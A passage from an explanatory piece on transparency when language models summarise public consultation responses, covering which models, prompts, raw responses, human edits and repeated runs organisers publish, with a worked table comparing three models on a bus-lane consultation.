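### What to publish

Officials who run several models can pick the draft they like best. To prevent this, the organiser can announce the models, the prompts and the rule for combining the outputs before the consultation closes. If people might write responses designed to manipulate the model, the organiser can instead lodge the prompts with an independent body and publish them afterwards. The Department for Transport is testing its own tool against such attacks.

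The opinions themselves are the most valuable thing to publish, because outsiders can then check the summary without the organiser's help. Canada released the public's responses as well as the experts' reports, which made Geist's check, Mahajan's audit and BetaKit's keyword count possible. BetaKit found words related to economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and words related to harms in 34.6%. The official summary had included no such numbers. A keyword count is crude, since someone who writes "privacy" may be praising a company's safeguards, but anyone who doubts the figures can repeat the count with a different list of words.

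Publishing people's opinions requires their consent, and removing names doesn't always make the opinions anonymous. A comment about getting a wheelchair from a particular house to a particular bus stop may identify its writer. If people haven't agreed to publication, the organiser can give an independent auditor access to the responses and publish the auditor's findings.

The organiser should name the specific snapshot of the model. ISED's report lists "Claude Haiku" and "Gemini Flash", but each name covers several releases. The organiser should also publish the code and settings, because the procedure around the model can greatly affect the result. The Department for Transport tried four ways of clustering points that a model had extracted from responses, and the share of themes identified by humans that each method recovered ranged from 58% to 81%.

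The record should also include any changes people made to the models' work. Without the unedited text, nobody can tell whether a model or an official removed a disagreement. The department already has reviewers explain in a comment why they kept, changed or added each theme, so publishing those comments would take little extra work.

Finally, the organiser should publish repeated outputs from each model, ideally as many as the test for comparing snapshots needs. For the bus lane, a short table could accompany the summary:

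| View | Model P: runs that mention it | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the lane | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Opposition to the lane | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Wheelchair access | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Support and opposition come out the same here whichever model is used, so the council can report them with some confidence. But whether the summary mentions wheelchair access depends heavily on the model, so the council has reason to read the ten comments, regardless of what most models left out.
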